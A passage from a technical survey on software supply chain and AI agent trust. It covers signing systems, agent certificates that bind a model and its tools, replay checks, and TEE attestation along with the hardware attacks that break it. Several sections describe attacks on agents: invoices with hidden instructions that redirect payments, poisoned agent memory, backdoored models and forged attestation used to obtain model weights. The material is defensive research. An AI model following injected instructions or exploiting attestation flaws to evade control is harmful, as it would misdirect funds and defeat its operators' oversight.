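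The build platform was assumed to keep outsiders' code away from the build and its credential, but it did not. The provenance that npm generates meets the second of SLSA's build levels, which does not require this isolation. The third level does, and the SLSA project argues that a platform meeting it would have prevented the attack. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument is sound for this case. An alert for packages published by failed build runs would have been much simpler and could have exposed the attack within minutes, because both runs that published malicious packages failed.

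Stricter isolation would probably not have stopped a similar attack two months later. Microsoft (2026) reports that on 14 July, attackers used an automated account to add code to the release branches of AsyncAPI, another JavaScript project. The project's normal process then built and published five malicious versions. Their provenance was accurate, down to the exact commits, but nobody in the project had authorised those commits. The release process did not check whether an account able to add code to a release branch also had permission to release it. Someone had demonstrated this weakness in April, and a proposed fix was still under review when the attack happened.

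A similar attack had hit Red Hat's packages on 1 June. Unit 42 counts at least 32 compromised packages and traces them to an employee's hijacked account, which the attacker used to bypass code review. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* points out that the packages passed every trust control on their way to users. SLSA's newer source track is meant for such cases. It records whether a change went through the required review, so a recipient could reject a package built from unreviewed code even if the build itself was faultless.

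### DiVerify's several sources

Many registries now use signing systems in which a developer logs in to an account and receives a single-use signing key. This removes the long-lived key that a thief could copy, but anyone who takes over the account can sign. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias, 2026) proposes DiVerify, a system that requires evidence from several independent sources.

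A developer who signs a release with DiVerify might have to log in to GitHub, prove they have a hardware security key and use a recognised computer. Each piece of evidence includes the same fresh session number, so an attacker cannot combine a stolen login from last week with other evidence from today. DiVerify can also require a part of the processor that the signing tool does not control to attest that the tool is unaltered. The recipient's software checks all of this evidence against a policy before it accepts the package.

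Okafor and colleagues prove that if a policy requires evidence from k different sources and attackers control fewer than k of them, at least one piece of evidence must be genuine. With three required sources, an attacker who has taken over two still needs the developer's real cooperation for the third. The sources have to be separate, because someone who controls an e-mail address may be able to take over two accounts linked to it. A policy can also accept alternative combinations of sources, for example when a developer replaces a computer, and an attacker will choose the easiest combination.

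DiVerify's protection depends on its settings. At the lowest level, it requires only a login, so someone with a stolen account can still get code signed. The version easiest to add to existing systems does not attest the signing tool, so a tampered tool can still produce acceptable signatures. The overhead is low in all versions. Signing took between 42 and 392 milliseconds on average, and the evidence added at most 28.5 kilobytes, or about 1.5% of an average Python package. These figures come from a prototype with ten runs per configuration, and Okafor and colleagues have not yet tested it in realistic use.

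DiVerify would not stop a misled agent, because the account, the security key, the computer and the signing tool would all be genuine, and DiVerify does not examine what the signed code does. An agent on a company server might also have access to all the sources, and then their independence would add little protection. One source could be a security key that a person has to touch, but then every signature would again have to wait for that person.

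The same tradeoff applies to the registry attacks. If AsyncAPI had required a maintainer's security key for each release, the automated account could not have produced an acceptable release alone, but the project would have given up fully automatic releases. In a case like SolarWinds, where the company's own staff sign an altered build, all of DiVerify's evidence could be genuine. Okafor and colleagues suggest adding build provenance to the policy, which would help if the build platform were better isolated than TanStack's. They also acknowledge that many recipients never verify signatures.

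### Who learns that a signature is no longer good

If the company discovers that the invoice agent has signed a malicious script, it first needs a complete list of what else the agent signed. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype keeps an ordinary log that an intruder could edit, and they recommend tamper-evident records for real use. The session expires after five minutes, which prevents further signatures, but those the agent has already obtained remain valid.

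The company then has to notify every machine that accepts its signatures. For software signed under a certificate, it usually does this by having the certificate revoked. A machine detects the revocation only when it checks the certificate's status, and it may not check again for a program that is already installed.

OpenAI had to replace certificates twice in the spring of 2026. In April, intruders may have had access to a system that certifies its Mac apps and could have used it to make convincing forgeries. Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) reports that users had 30 days to update before the revoked certificate could block new downloads and first launches. In May, the TanStack attack reached two employees' devices, according to The Record. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), dated 13 May, gave Mac users until 12 June to update,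 also 30 days. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had altered its software, but if someone had signed a forged app, some Macs might have accepted it during those weeks.

Such delays mainly protect honest users, because an immediate block would also stop the genuine apps. Defenders faced the same problem with ConnectWise and Atera. Blocking the certificate would have disabled software that many businesses depended on, and blocking individual files didn't work because every altered installer had a new hash. Unmitigated Risk recommends a separate certificate for each product, so that revoking one disables less software. The company could likewise give the invoice agent its own signing key and revoke it without affecting its other software.

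Thirty days is far too long for a malicious package. Microsoft observed a download of one of the AsyncAPI packages 19 minutes after its release. The registry can remove the package and security products can block its exact hash, both of which are much faster than replacing a certificate. Revoking the provenance would make little sense, since it is still a true record of how the package was built. As with the Paperclip skills, companies still have to delete stored copies themselves.

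To revoke a compromised account or tool, DiVerify publishes a new version of the policy that no longer accepts it. The new version must be signed with two separate keys, so someone who steals only one cannot weaken the policy. Recipients' machines store the highest version number they have accepted and reject older versions.

A machine that has not yet received the new policy keeps using the old one until it expires. If a policy issued on Monday is valid for seven days and the company revokes the agent's key on Tuesday, a machine that misses the update could accept malicious scripts until the following Monday. A one-hour validity period would reduce this risk considerably, but any machine that lost its connection for more than an hour would also refuse genuine software.

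## Certificates that bind an agent to its model and tools

The invoice agent's signing key stays the same when someone replaces the agent's model, edits its instructions or gives it a new tool. A supplier that receives a signed request can verify the key but learns nothing about the software that used it. A more informative identifier would have to change whenever an important part of the agent changed, but stay the same while the agent did its ordinary work of reading new invoices.

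### Signed models in NVIDIA's catalogue

A model's weights are the easiest part of an agent to identify because they stay fixed until someone retrains or replaces them. But nobody can spot tampering by reading them. Google (2025) describes models as an "uninspectable collection of weights" and recommends signing them for that reason. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common signature format that the Open Source Security Foundation developed with companies including NVIDIA.

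NVIDIA uses this format in its NGC catalogue, from which customers download models. Just before publishing a model, NVIDIA computes a hash of every file in it, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. It lists these hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If someone later replaces only the tokenizer, verification fails. The signature is in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model.

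NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in the catalogue. Another NVIDIA documentation page describes signing every model as an eventual goal, so customers should check each model for the "Signed" badge.

According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's model-serving software automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, but the customer has to verify the signature separately. To do this, the customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs an open-source tool. All three downloads come from NVIDIA, so an attacker who controlled the download service could replace them together. A customer who checked the signature against a certificate saved earlier would notice the forgery.

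The same tool also accepts signatures from people who log in to an account instead of keeping a long-term key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the customer then enters the identity of the expected signer. This is necessary because a stranger can also produce a valid signature.

A verified model can still behave badly, like any other signed software. NVIDIA's catalogue includes a signed version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, and NVIDIA's signature would still verify if Meta's training had introduced a fault. The signature covers no part of the agent except the model. A supplier that deals with the invoice agent over a network cannot verify the signature because it never receives the weights.

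### The fields of an agent certificate

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate for the configured agent. The design distinguishes an agent's tools from the messages it receives. The model receives both as text, but tools determine which actions are possible, while messages influence which of those actions the agent chooses. The certificate covers tools because they change fairly seldom, and leaves out messages because they change all the time.

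| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's identifier, its public key and the identifier of whoever issued the certificate |
| Model | Provider, model name and version |
| Tools | The name, version, hash and permissions of each tool |
| Limits | How sensitive the agent's credentials may be, how far it may delegate, which models are allowed and how many requests it may make |
| Repeatability | Whether a second run should give the same output, a similar output or neither |
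| Validity | Start and end dates |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over the certificate |

Zhou calls the list of tools a skills manifest. Software puts the list into a fixed order and format, then computes

H = SHA-256(names, versions, hashes and permissions of all tools).

Two agents with the same tools therefore get the same value, and changing one permission changes it. The hash of an open-source tool covers its source code. For a closed tool, the hash covers only the public description (the name, version and request format), so a supplier could change the code without changing the hash.

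The model field has a similar weakness because it contains a name instead of a hash of the weights. Companies that rent a model through an online service usually have no weights to hash. If the service ran a different model under the same name, the certificate would still look correct.

An agent can issue certificates to other agents that work for it, but only with limits equal to or narrower than its own. The permitted number of further delegations must fall at each step, so an agent cannot create an endless chain of agents.

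### Adding a tool

Suppose the invoice agent holds a certificate for a PDF reader and a payment tool, and then installs a currency converter. The next time it requests access to the payment system, a verifier traces the certificate back to a trusted person or organisation, compares the hash of the current tools with the certified one, checks whether the agent may use credentials this sensitive, and checks whether the certificate has been revoked. Installing the converter changed the hash, so the agent loses access to the payment system until the company issues a new certificate.

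This is strict, but it prevents an agent from gaining abilities unnoticed while its credentials stay valid. It also detects changes to a tool's source code even when its name and version stay the same.

However, the verifier needs an accurate list of the current tools. If the agent's computer supplies the list, an attacker who controls that computer can send the old list instead. A gateway that compares every tool call with the certificate would detect any call to the currency converter, as long as the agent could not bypass the gateway.

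Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than 100 microseconds. But somebody also has to decide whether each new version is acceptable. To reduce this work, Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and entries that accept a range of versions. A range could admit a malicious release, as in the axios case.

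The certificate can list Python as a tool, but not the scripts the invoice agent will write. For tools that can run any code, Zhou recommends a sandbox or monitoring. Zhou calculates that full monitoring would take at least as much computing as the agent's own work.

### Running the model again

Since the certificate contains only the model's name, the company needs another way to detect a substituted model, such as hardware attestation. Where attestation is unavailable, Zhou proposes replay, in which a verifier runs the declared model on a recorded input with the same settings and compares the result with the agent's original output. The agent cannot replace the input afterwards, because the person or agent that sent it also signed its hash.

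In the repeatability field, "full" requires identical outputs and "statistical" requires a minimum similarity. Zhou's main measure of similarity, CharMatch, counts the positions where both texts have the same character and divides the count by the length of the longer text. "PAY 350" and "PAY 850" match in six of seven positions, so they score 0.857, which would have passed the 0.85 minimum in one of Zhou's tests. The company should therefore require identical outputs for payments.

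Replaying every invoice would double the computing cost, so a company would normally check a sample. Let p be the share of ordinary inputs on which a substitute model would fail the comparison. The chance that it passes n independent, randomly chosen checks is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the company accepts a risk α of being deceived, it sets this expression equal to α and solves for p:

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 50 checks and a 1% risk, the limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/50), or about 8.8% (Zhou gives 8.9%). A substitute that failed on more than 8.8% of inputs would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 50 checks. With 200 checks, the limit falls to 2.3%.

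These checks are useful against a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model for everyone, but much weaker against theft. If the company handles 1,000 invoices a day, up to 88 results could be altered each day without exceeding the 8.8% limit. A model that misdirected one payment in 1,000 would pass 50 checks about 95% of the time, and the company would need roughly 4,600 checks to lower the limit to 0.1%. The company should also draw its sample from invoices the agent has already processed, because a dishonest host could recognise special test invoices and run the declared model only for those.

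An honest agent also has to pass, but many models don't produce the same output reliably. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at the setting that should make their outputs most predictable. Repeated outputs from Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average CharMatch of 0.987, compared with 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Outputs from different models averaged 0.114. At the best single threshold for all nine models, the share of genuine repeats rejected and the share of other models' outputs accepted added up to about 43%.

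If each genuine repeat passes 99% of the time, an honest agent passes all 50 checks only about 61% of the time. The guarantee is therefore practical only for models whose outputs are very repeatable, or for companies willing to investigate failures by hand. The verifier also needs access to the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn, and permission to read the invoices.

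Verification is also harder when agents pass work to one another. Suppose one agent extracts the amount from an invoice and another pays it. If nobody can verify the first agent, replaying the second shows only that it correctly handled the amount it received. Zhou proves that this gap affects every later agent in the chain, and recommends using the most repeatable models in the middle of the chain or having a person check the result after an unverifiable step.

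### Proofs of execution

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, which others can check without seeing the private data involved. With such a proof, a verifier would not need to run the model again. According to Zhou, BAID, a 2025 system, proves the model's whole computation. Zhou cites figures of about 120 seconds to produce the proof for each interaction with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 10 milliseconds to check it, but did not rebuild the system.

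At one interaction per invoice, 1,000 invoices a day would require about 33 hours of proving each day. A company could spread this over several machines, but the agent often makes more than one model call per invoice, and a larger model would presumably take longer. Zhou considers the proving time acceptable for uses such as financial settlement. The company would get a proof for every interaction it chose to prove, without relying on a similarity threshold or sampling.

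BAID ties the proof to the agent's program, which doesn't change when the agent discovers a new tool. So the company would still need the certificate's hash of the tools.

Zhou also built a proof that takes much less computation but shows only that the original and replayed outputs are similar enough. It takes about 0.17 seconds for outputs of 1,024 characters and 0.75 seconds for 4,096. The verifier doesn't see either output, which solves the privacy problem of replay. But the proof doesn't show that the declared model wrote the replayed output, so the verifier has to trust whoever ran the replay.

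### What Zhou's experiments found

To test replay against deliberate tampering, Zhou trained hidden backdoors into three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Replay detected the altered models in at least 90% of cases in each of 357 configurations, and in about 99% on average with ten prompts. The altered models were probably easy to detect, because their outputs had an average CharMatch of only 0.057 with the originals, lower than the score between unrelated models in the repeatability test. Zhou acknowledges that other training methods might make tampering harder to detect.

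In a second experiment, Zhou tested the whole system on a research assistant made up of five agents, which used Claude models through Anthropic's online service. The system detected all seven attacks Zhou tried, including an added tool, a tool with altered code, a different model and a forged record, while ordinary login checks and standard activity logs detected none. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, and the checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly a minute.

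These results confirm that the checks work on the violations they were designed for, but are less informative about an attacker who has studied the system. In the model-substitution test, for example, the certificate listed Claude Sonnet 4 and the agent openly used Claude Haiku 4.5, so comparing the names was enough to detect the substitution. An agent that falsely reported the expected name would have passed that check. Only the seventh attack required replay, and its output had zero similarity to the genuine output.

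### Agent Trust Infrastructure

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose a system for agents from different organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners, so the organisations need no common authority. Before calling the model, ATI checks the running model, the selected tools and a hash of the system prompt (the standing text that sets out the agent's role and rules) against approved values. Zhou's certificate has no field for the system prompt.

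ATI then applies a few fixed rules to each tool call. For instance, one organisation's request may read another's records but not change them, and nobody can process the same transaction twice.

Nguyen and Husain tested ATI in a simulation of eight universities whose agents handled tasks such as admissions and financial aid. They ran 14 attacks, most of them 75 times, across five models and five wordings. The table shows how often eight of the attacks were stopped:

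| Attack | Without ATI | With ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Another model replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned tool replaces the web-search tool | 79% | 100% |
| Someone changes the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| The sender uses an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a processed transaction | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
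| Data contain hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Without ATI, an attack failed only when the model refused or did not follow it. The replacement model did its task, so its behaviour did not reveal the substitution. Comparing it with the approved model detected the substitution every time.

Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%, though Nguyen and Husain inferred some of these values from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Results for attacks that no check addressed varied by 10 to 25 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Four of the five models that judged the outcomes were also among those tested. Harmless tasks succeeded about equally often with and without ATI, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

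The simulated checks are weaker than the table suggests. ATI identified its one pinned tool by its module and function names, so altered code under the same names would presumably have passed. Zhou's hash of the source code would have detected the change. ATI also checked only the first agent a request reached, so an altered agent further along could still have taken part.

Nguyen and Husain say they do not measure binaries (the compiled programs), containers (the packages in which programs run) or the host computer. They have released a separate software package that makes the caller's host send a signed report of the model, tools and prompt to the receiving organisation. If an attacker controls the host, the report can be false. The attack results come from the simulation, which ran the check in the same process as the agent and used no signed reports.

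### An invoice with hidden instructions

Neither scheme would stop the invoice whose small print redirects a payment. Under Zhou's scheme, the hash of the tools still matches, so the agent keeps its access to the payment system. Under ATI, all three comparisons succeed. In the simulation, agents with ATI stopped 52% of prompt injections and unprotected agents stopped 51%, which confirms that the comparisons offer no protection here. The choice of model mattered far more, since two of the models never resisted the attack and another resisted it 93% of the time.

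Replay could even make the payment look legitimate. The verifier would give the declared model the same invoice, including the small print, and would probably get the same payment instruction. A zero-knowledge proof would also be valid, because the model did compute that response to that invoice. Zhou lists replay as a way to detect phishing links in an agent's output. This should work if someone changed the output after the model produced it, but if the recorded input contained an instruction to add the link, the model would probably add it again during replay.

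Zhou's scheme does help after the damage is done. Both sides sign a record of each exchange, and each record includes the hash of the one before it, so later changes are detectable. Zhou presents these records as a means of tracing, and investigators could use them to find the invoice that introduced the instruction, if the company had kept the original text. Otsuka and colleagues propose research into credentials that would be revoked when an agent starts to behave unusually, but a single payment to a new account may not look unusual enough to trigger revocation.

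Limits on actions offer more protection. An agent whose certificate includes no payment tool cannot pay anyone, even if an invoice contains instructions to do so. The invoice agent needs that tool, so it would also need a rule like Sambrook and Sovio's, which fixes the recipient in advance. ATI's rule against changing another organisation's records offers similar protection, because it blocks the change regardless of why the agent attempted it.

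### Memory that changes every day

Many agents keep notes between tasks. The invoice agent might record that one supplier always sends two copies of each invoice, and that another has a new bank account. After a month, its decisions could depend heavily on notes that nobody approved.

Zhou deliberately leaves memory out of the hash. Otherwise the agent would lose its access every time it wrote a note, and the company would need a new certificate at least daily. The certificate therefore stays valid even if new memories lead the agent to treat the same invoice quite differently. Zhou did not test an agent whose memory changes.

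Nguyen and Husain did not test one either. ATI has no separate check for memory, so the result would depend on how the developers built the agent. If the runtime adds the notes to the system prompt, the prompt's hash changes and ATI refuses the agent the next morning. If the runtime passes the notes to the model separately, ATI accepts the agent without checking them.

Memory also complicates replay, because to repeat a decision from three weeks ago, the verifier needs the notes as they were then. Without them, an uncompromised agent could fail the comparison. The agent writes the notes, and the sender's signature on the invoice doesn't cover them, so a compromised agent could supply false notes that make its earlier output look reasonable. The company could prevent this by storing a signed hash of the memory outside the agent's control before each task, along with a copy of the notes.

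Hostile input can also enter an agent's memory and take effect later. On Monday, the agent might read a fraudulent invoice and note a false bank account for a supplier. On Thursday, a genuine invoice arrives and the agent pays the false account. The model, tools and system prompt match on both days, and Thursday's input contains nothing suspicious. The company can reduce this risk by keeping bank details in a database that the agent can only read, and having the payment tool take the account number from there instead of from the agent's notes.

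## Attested execution in hardware-isolated environments

The certificate checks on the invoice agent are only as reliable as the computer that reports its model, tools and prompt. With remote attestation, the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) makes this report, signing its record of the loaded software with a key that even the computer's administrator should not be able to access. A vendor can then withhold the agent's decryption key until it receives a satisfactory record.

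### From measurement to decryption key

Suppose the agent's vendor has encrypted the model's weights and keeps the decryption key on its own key server. When the company starts the agent, the exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. The TEE loads the runtime, and the hardware computes a hash of it, which engineers call the measurement.
2. The key server sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
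3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a public key that the runtime has just generated inside the TEE.
4. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement is on its list of approved values.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the report and sends it. The runtime then decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

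The challenge prevents replay. Without it, someone could save Monday's report, install an altered runtime on Tuesday and resend Monday's report. The public key ensures that only the runtime in the TEE can read the reply, even if another program on the server intercepts it.

The first four steps give the vendor information but do not stop the company from starting an altered runtime. The fifth step restricts where the sealed weights can be read. If one byte of the runtime changes, the measurement changes, the key server withholds the key, and the weights stay unreadable. This key comes from outside the machine after a check, whereas the environmental keys of 1998 were derived from values that other software on the machine could also read. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future* describes key brokers that work this way and also release credentials. The company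 could store the payment system's password with such a broker, so that a copy of the agent on an unapproved machine could not make payments.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so a TEE in the main processor is not enough for them. The industry has recently extended TEEs to graphics processors and to the connection between the two, according to Martinez in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here's where to start*. The vendor should require evidence about both before it releases the key.

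According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for whole virtual machines, a verifier still has to trust that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, that it keeps its root keys safe, and that its security firmware has no exploitable flaws. The primer adds that attestation, like a signature, does not show that the code is correct.

A mistake in an agent's approved runtime could undo the sealing. If the runtime let the agent's tools read the decrypted weights and open any network connection, the agent could send out an unsealed copy. The vendor can reduce this risk by building the egress rule into the runtime. The rule then affects the measurement, so a server running a version without it never gets the key. This is probably the most useful thing attestation adds to egress control, because the vendor no longer has to rely on the company to configure a firewall.

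The vendor can't take back a key it has released. If the vendor removes a faulty runtime from its approved list, a server already running that runtime keeps the weights in memory. Martinez notes that a TEE can repeat attestation during operation, so the vendor could design the runtime to erase the weights when a later check fails.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A developer may claim to run a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls, but a customer who uses the agent over the internet can't see whether the guardrail is running. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use attestation to provide evidence that it is running while keeping the developer's agent private.

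They put the guardrail into a public wrapper program, f. The TEE loads and measures f first, and f then loads the private agent and handles everything that goes in or out of it. When a user sends a question x, f runs the agent under the guardrail and produces an answer r. It also computes

d = Hash(x, r),

and the TEE signs a report that contains both d and the measurement of f. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and hashes the question and answer to see whether the result equals d. If all three checks succeed, the guardrail program handled this answer to this question. The user learns nothing about the agent's instructions.

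Jin and colleagues built a version for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE service in which the user has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. The TEE contained a small Linux system, OpenClaw, the guardrail code and a local server that handled all the agent's model calls. The models ran outside the TEE. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an online service, and one of the two guardrails used a different online service to send text to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The proof therefore covers the program that called Llama Guard, but not the model weights that classified the text.

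The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust that service. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for any trusted computer that fetches outside data. The computer can establish where the data came from but not whether they are correct.

The TEE made each task noticeably slower:

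| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's answer in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check with web searches | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's answer in the factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed report took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues consider these delays acceptable for a chatbot. The cost rose much more, from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour, because the whole guardrail system has to fit into the TEE's memory. Running the machine all month would cost about $140 instead of $8, which a business could easily afford but might be too much for a hobbyist with a free bot.

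The user's checks detected every simulated attack, including 10 changes to the guardrail's code and 100 changes to answers. This confirms that the software works, but any correct use of hashes and signatures should produce the same result. The guardrails' accuracy is more informative. Llama Guard recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in the safety test, so a user could receive a harmful answer with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it.

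Jin and colleagues warn against treating the proof as evidence of safety. Users can verify the guardrail only if it is public, so a malicious developer can study it and find wording that gets past it. They recommend that users demand proofs only for guardrails that the research community has tested and accepted. They also warn that the private agent, which the TEE does not measure, might run commands that bypass the guardrail. They suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts. The invoice agent would still write scripts after loading, so the wrapper would have to run them in a separate sandbox.

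The demonstration on Telegram, a messaging service, has another gap because its attestation report covers the agent's answer but not the user's question. In the demonstration, a user asks whether to invest $20,000 of savings in a new cryptocurrency, and the agent advises against it and attaches a report. A dishonest developer could get a genuine report for the answer "Yes, that is a safe choice" and attach it to a different question. The full design prevents this by including the input, x, in the hash and producing a new report for every input.

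### When the code is private

A user can interpret the measurement in a guardrail proof because the wrapper is public. The agent is private and unmeasured, so the developer could rewrite its instructions between two answers without changing the measurement. Measuring the agent as well would reveal such a change, but the user could not tell from the hash what the agent does. A matching hash the next day would show that the agent had not changed, but not whether it was already stealing data.

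One solution is to let an auditor read the private code and publish its hash. Certified repositories work this way, but everyone has to trust the auditor. Jin and colleagues argue that no auditor has everyone's trust when agents operate across many platforms.

Another is to perform the audit inside a TEE. Jin and colleagues cite "attestable audits", proposed by Schnabl and others in 2025, which give users evidence that the model they are dealing with has passed a security audit. With the general attestation protocol, such an audit could work as follows. The audit program f and the test questions x are public, and the model s is secret. Inside the TEE, the program computes

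r = f(x, s),

where r contains the test score and a hash of the model. The TEE signs a report that covers f, x and r. Suppose the model scores 96 out of 100 and its hash is h. Anyone can now check that the public audit program gave this score to a model with hash h, without seeing the model. When the developer later offers the model to customers, a second TEE loads it with a public runtime and reports its hash. If that hash is also h, the customers are using the audited model.

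This would provide the cryptographic link that model cards lack. The company could also learn much more from it than from a hash alone. For example, an auditor could give the invoice agent 1,000 sample invoices, some with hidden instructions, and publish an attested count of the payments the agent sent to the wrong account.

The count would be only as informative as the test. If the sample invoices were public, the developer could train the model to handle exactly those. The auditor could keep them secret, since a TEE can hide the test from the developer and the model from the auditor, but customers would then have to trust the auditor's choice of invoices. Every change to the model also requires a new audit. Jin and colleagues see an advantage in their own method, because a developer can adopt a well-tested guardrail without repeating a full audit. A cautious customer might reasonably ask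 for both methods, since they meet different needs.

### Attacks on the memory

Manufacturers designed these TEEs to protect code from a machine's administrator, but not from someone who opens the machine. Experiments since 2025 contradict a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. RAND repeats this claim. In the experiments, researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and its memory.

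KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced the Battering RAM attack in September 2025. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes WireTap, an attack that Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed against SGX, one of Intel's TEEs. Both attacks worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. The WireTap team then extended its work to DDR5 with TEE.fail. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented another attack on DDR5. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* gives its cost and the access it needs.

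| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | The server's memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation on Intel SGX, because the signing key leaks |
| TEE.fail | The server's memory and its kernel | Under $1,000 | Secrecy and attestation on newer Intel and AMD servers |
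| DDRop | The server's memory, briefly, and its software | Under $200 | Control of protected virtual machines and attestation on Intel TDX, with a smaller effect on AMD |

The loss of attestation is the most serious result for certification. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the TEE.fail team forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek adds that the stolen keys can defeat NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors, so an attacker can run AI workloads without TEE protection. The vendor's key server could not detect such a forgery from the signature, so it would release the key to an ordinary computer whose owner could copy the weights.

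The manufacturers had assumed that nobody could get between the processor and the memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Battering RAM and TEE.fail both exploit a shortcut in the encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. An earlier version of SGX varied the ciphertext with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* therefore considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. DDRop exploits a separate gap, in that the processor cannot verify whether encrypted data are current and may accept an old value as new.

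Intel declared WireTap and Battering RAM outside the scope of its protection and did not plan to list them as vulnerabilities. It said that an integrity feature in newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD planned no mitigations for the memory attack reported by the KU Leuven team (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) or for TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Both companies gave similar answers about DDRop. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists updates against another attack that requires physical access, even though AMD considers that attack out of scope too. AMD could address it with new firmware, whereas the interposer attacks exploit the memory hardware itself.

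The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider with guarded buildings, though KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible threats even there. The position is much less reassuring for a vendor that wants to protect an agent from its own customer. The customer owns the server, controls its software and can open it at any time, so it already has the access these attacks require, and the equipment costs far less than a large model is worth.

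### Which machine signed the report

A measurement identifies software but not the machine running it. If someone copied the encrypted weights and the approved runtime to a rented server with a genuine TEE, that server would produce the same measurement. The vendor's key server would then release the decryption key unless it also checked which machine sent the request.

This check matters more now that attestation keys can leak. A thief could buy one genuine server, extract its key and use it to sign reports for other computers, without entering the company's building. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust, and says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse machines across different types of TEE. A list of endorsed machines would stop the thief with a private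 server but not a dishonest employee at an endorsed data centre.

An attacker may also be able to redirect the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. A client could verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The public key in the third step of the protocol is also meant to tie the evidence to the connection, so including one may not be enough. The flaw affected real products, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

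Some attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, with a success rate of 100%. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a later software attack with similar results. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips, using software alone. AMD ties these keys to firmware versions so that a machine can prove it is up to date. An attacker with the root secret could presumably produce the key for any version, so a verifier could no longer rely on that proof.

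These software attacks are probably more relevant to a misbehaving agent than the interposers are, because an agent cannot install a circuit board in a server by itself. It might gain the access the software attacks require by taking control of the host's software, but it would not have that access while confined to its own virtual machine.

### Attesting to conduct with AEGIS

Attestation would not detect a successful prompt injection even on flawless hardware, because the injection does not change the measurement. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes attesting to what an agent does. The researchers built their system, AEGIS, for supercomputers, where agents from many projects share storage and processors. An agent there has all its user's permissions, and an attacker who misleads it can use them without stealing a password.

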